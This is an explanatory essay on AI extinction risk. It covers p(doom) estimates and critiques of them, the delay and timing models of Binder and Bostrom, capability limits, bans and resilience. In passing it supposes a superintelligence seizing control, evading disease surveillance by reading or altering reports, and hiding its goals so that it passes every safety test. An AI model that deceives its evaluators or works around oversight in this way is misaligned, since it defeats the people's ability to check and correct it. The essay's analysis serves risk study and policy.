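People in the AI industry call their personal estimates of the risk from AI "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Some use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given a p(doom) of 99.99%. Hinton has given 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

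In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. She points out that answers in nearly every group in the 2022 tournament ranged from 0% to about 75%. In her view, the median of many baseless numbers is still baseless. She also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

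Such figures change easily as people repeat them. She describes Hubinger's estimate, for example, as a chance of more than 10% that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, which is six years earlier than the date in the original estimate.

How the question is asked can matter even more than who is asked. In a survey of American college graduates linked to the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the organisers gave people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, and the estimate was roughly a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are more used to thinking about probabilities, so the effect on them was probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

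Shendruk's criticism is strongest against the absolute numbers, which are too imprecise to base plans on the difference between 0.38% and 0.5%. Comparisons within one survey are somewhat more reliable, because if a forecaster exaggerates every probability tenfold, the ratios between them stay the same. But the ratios change if the exaggeration is uneven, and someone who has spent years thinking about AI may exaggerate that danger more than the others.

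The computer scientist Newport makes a different complaint in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He thinks Hubinger's "AI" means one narrow kind of system, a language-model agent that has hacking tools and few safety checks and runs for days unsupervised. He argues that companies could stop developing such agents and lose almost none of their expected revenue. If so, Hubinger's 10% is unlike a forecast of an asteroid strike, because it depends on decisions that his employer and its competitors are still making.

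Newport doesn't believe that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because he thinks their abilities are too uneven. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which makes his view harder to rely on. He is also judging a machine that nobody has built, and he has no more data on it than Hubinger has.

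## Does the difference change what should be done?

Governments already pay for defences against nuclear war and disease. The response test is whether those defences would fail if a superintelligence caused the war or the outbreak. Most would still do some good, but a superintelligence could notice them and plan around them.

### Old defences against a new cause

| Defence | Use against the older risks | Use if a superintelligence is the cause |
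|---|---|---|
| Fewer nuclear weapons | Makes a large war less deadly | Leaves the AI fewer weapons to seize, but it could use something else |
| Disease surveillance | Catches outbreaks early | May catch a first attempt, unless the AI designs a germ that tests miss |
| Food reserves | Feed people until harvests recover | Help only if the AI stops or breaks down |
| Refuges | Keep some people out of reach | Help until the AI looks for them |
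| Peace between great powers | Makes nuclear war less likely | Gives governments less reason to rush AI |

An AI could not use a warhead that had been dismantled. To build another, it would need plutonium or uranium, a factory and time. Disease surveillance is easier to defeat because it depends on information. An AI that could read the reports would know what doctors were looking for, and one that could alter them might hide an outbreak for weeks. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, the machine orders custom DNA from commercial laboratories. Checks on such orders could stop that plan, but not an AI with its own laboratory. Arms reduction and disease control therefore work only against weapons an AI would get from people.

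Food reserves and refuges help people who survive the initial catastrophe. If an AI released a disease and then broke down because nobody maintained its power supply, the survivors would face an ordinary pandemic, and the usual measures would help them. If the AI kept running, it could find a secret refuge through satellite pictures, building records or an order for ten years' worth of tinned food. If its factories overheated the planet, a refuge would help only while its cooling system worked.

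A defence can deter an attack without being unbeatable. In the world of 100 units, the AI still gains by attacking if it loses 8 units in the fight to take the last 10. If better defences raise the loss to 12 units, it does better by leaving people alone. This protection lasts until the AI finds a way to attack that loses fewer than 10 units.

Preventing war would help against nearly everything on the list. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Toby Ord guessed that ruling out a war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century.

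### What only the AI case calls for

Alignment research has no counterpart among defences against older threats, because a virus or a cloud of soot has no goals to correct. Even partial success might prevent extinction if sparing people would take as small a share of an AI's resources as Christiano thinks. But alignment would not stop gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues think could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked.

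Limits on capability keep a machine too weak to defeat people without changing its goals. They resemble arms control, except that there is no agreed way to measure how capable an AI is, whereas inspectors can count missiles.

The third measure is for developers to keep a shared pace. Bostrom estimated in 2026 that the leading developer was only a few months ahead, so if it slowed down alone, it would soon lose its lead and gain little time for safety work.

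### How much does waiting cost?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk grows with the time people spend in a situation, while a step risk comes from moving to a new one. For example, someone camped under an unstable cliff runs a small risk every night. Crossing a river to a safer camp is a single, larger risk, which may shrink if they wait for the water to fall. Asteroids are a state risk, since one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

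Nuclear war and engineered disease also threaten people year after year. If a safe superintelligence would end those dangers, every year without one has a cost. Suppose all the other hazards together carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Over 20 years, the chance is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

A 20-year delay therefore raises humanity's chance of survival only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least about 2 percentage points. If AI risk is 10% today and would be 5% after 20 years of research, waiting raises the chance of survival from 90% to 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. If the research would only bring AI risk down to 9%, waiting lowers the chance to about 89%.

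The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1%. The 2022 superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war, disease and natural disasters add up to about 0.09% by 2100, or roughly 0.001% a year. At that rate, a 20-year delay adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk, and almost any progress on safety would justify the delay. With Ord's estimates for nuclear war and engineered disease, which include disasters short of extinction, the added risk is about 0.7 points.

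The example also assumes that a safe AI would end all the other hazards. If it ended only half of them, waiting would add half as much risk. For the delay to help, it has to hold everywhere, and researchers have to make good use of it. The example also treats AI as a single step. If companies keep releasing stronger systems, each with its own risk, the danger from AI builds up year by year too.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out when to stop waiting. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-level ability.) The best moment is when another year of safety work would gain exactly as much as another year of other hazards would lose. If AI risk shrinks by a fraction *k* each year and the other hazards carry a yearly risk λ, that happens when AI risk has fallen to

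*p* = λ / (λ + *k*)

In Binder's example, *k* is 10% and λ is 0.1%, so *p* is about 1%. Binder also points out that if the yearly risk never drops below some fixed level above zero, launching is always right eventually, however dangerous the AI is, because otherwise something else is certain to kill everyone.

A government that cares mainly about its own survival may accept more risk. If it thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, then by the same formula it would launch at a risk of about 9%. Binder warns that a new safety technique could backfire by lowering the risk to a level that such a government accepts but humanity should not. In this model, though, the government would launch anyway once the risk fell to 9%. The technique would do harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have made the government wait longer.

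### Bostrom's answer in 2026

Bostrom has changed his emphasis more than once. In 2003 he wanted humanity to build superintelligence carefully but "as soon as possible". By 2014, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a post about his book, he thought the ongoing risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the one-time risk of the transition to it. This was a large part of why he considered fast progress in hardware undesirable.

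Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day. The paper considers only the interests of people alive now. It assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, or 1,400 years if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching it immediately would kill everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

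(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit drops to 33%.

Bostrom then allows for a delay during which AI becomes safer. His simplest timing model and Binder's lead to very different recommendations, even with the same rate of safety progress.

| | Binder | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other hazards | 2.5% yearly risk of death for each person alive now |
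| AI risk at the best time to launch | About 1% | About 19% |
| Best delay if AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year | About 29 years | About 8 months |

Most of the difference comes from what each model counts as a loss. A death from cancer during the wait counts as a loss in Bostrom's model but not in Binder's, because humanity survives.

In more detailed versions of his model, Bostrom often finds it best to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point, because researchers could study the real system. He also models safety tests, assuming that a system with a 50% chance of causing catastrophe fails them half the time. That assumption is optimistic for an AI that hides its goals, because such an AI could pass every test.

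The philosophical assumption matters even more. Bostrom notes that if future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk. In his online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to analyse timing from that point of view too but left it for future work. He adds that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper makes a good case that waiting does harm, but it does not show that people should accept a large risk of extinction to avoid that harm.

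### Changing the order

People may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive, as well as their timing. In 2002, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He doubted that a ban on a profitable technology could be completely effective. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for self-copying nanomachines, because a single release could be fatal. He wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to come before new biological weapons.

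The idea is harder to apply to AI because the protective technology and the dangerous one are often the same. An AI that follows instructions more reliably is safer in some ways, but it is also more useful to a terrorist and more profitable for its maker, who can then afford to build a stronger one. Bostrom thought superintelligence itself was worth speeding up because he hoped it would protect people from nanotechnology.

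Someone also has to pay for the protective technologies. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) recasts alignment as the problem of aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, including its markets, with this kind of development. Customers can easily tell whether a new AI writes better software, but not whether it would spare them once it no longer needed them. The market may therefore underfund the research that matters most for preventing extinction.

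### Pandemics, nuclear war and AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The comparison is useful for deciding how seriously to take AI. All three dangers cross borders, and in each case governments have to act before the worst has ever happened. Ord told Fitch that measuring a 1% risk by experiment might take a thousand trials, with about ten failures, but even one failure is too many when the result is extinction.

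The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is less useful for choosing policies. Health officials can contain many outbreaks after they begin, but there might be no second chance once a superintelligence had taken control. Many people also expect to profit from AI, and some hope it will cure their illnesses. Stopping AI might require them to give up those benefits, whereas hardly anyone profits from a pandemic or a nuclear war.

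Naming the three risks side by side also makes them look separate. If an AI designed a disease, a health ministry and an AI regulator might each assume that the other was responsible for preventing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that warnings of extinction from AI are mostly vague and seldom explain, step by step, how present systems could become a catastrophic threat. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell which steps a policy would interrupt.

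### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that companies should keep building smarter AI but preserve human control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of humanity's future.

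Their reasoning does not depend on indifference. They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. Limits could therefore help prevent kinds of disempowerment that alignment alone would not.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limiting model capability using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that typically gives the correct next word a 1-in-10 chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower number. Each company would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes perplexity as one candidate among several. He quotes a METR researcher who thinks it is much better than measuring computing power alone,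 because companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures and supported a shared pace, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. He argued that perplexity misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, that companies could easily game it, and that such a limit would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

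Kaplan's last point matters especially for indifference. If heavy reinforcement learning makes AIs more likely to have goals unlike those of any human character, as Marks and colleagues expect, a limit that covers only pretraining could push companies towards the kind of AI most likely to be indifferent to people.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures would be harder to reduce to one number, but they follow the process that could make a takeover sudden. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

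### Bans and resilience

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to go much further and ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition would end once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it.

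A ban makes the most sense for someone who thinks AI risk is very high and the yearly risk from everything else is low. Bostrom lists several ways a ban could go wrong that the delay calculation leaves out. Work might move to secret programmes or less cooperative countries, a military exemption might concentrate research on weapons, and enforcement might require a dangerously powerful state. Computers and algorithms might also keep improving during the ban, which could make AI advance explosively once the ban ended. These are reasons to design a ban carefully, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are, so they don't show that a ban would be worse than continuing.

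In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it leads to superintelligence. RAND similarly argues that the ability to withstand and recover from disruption becomes more important as AI risk grows more severe.

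Resilience measures such as backup power, working hospitals and trusted sources of information could keep the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario from causing a collapse. They would help much less against a superintelligence that had already taken control and could attack the repairs. Kapoor and his colleagues could reply that people should not plan mainly for a machine that may never exist. But if a society waited for evidence of such a machine, the evidence might come too late to prevent a takeover.

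Some preparations make sense under either view. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends measures meant to be cheap, or clearly useful, even if AI never automates AI research. One candidate is technology for checking whether developers keep their promises. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government and industry to develop it together. Bostrom imagines the United States and China temporarily suspending large training runs, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres are idle. Neither country would have much reason to stop if it couldn't check that the other had stopped too.
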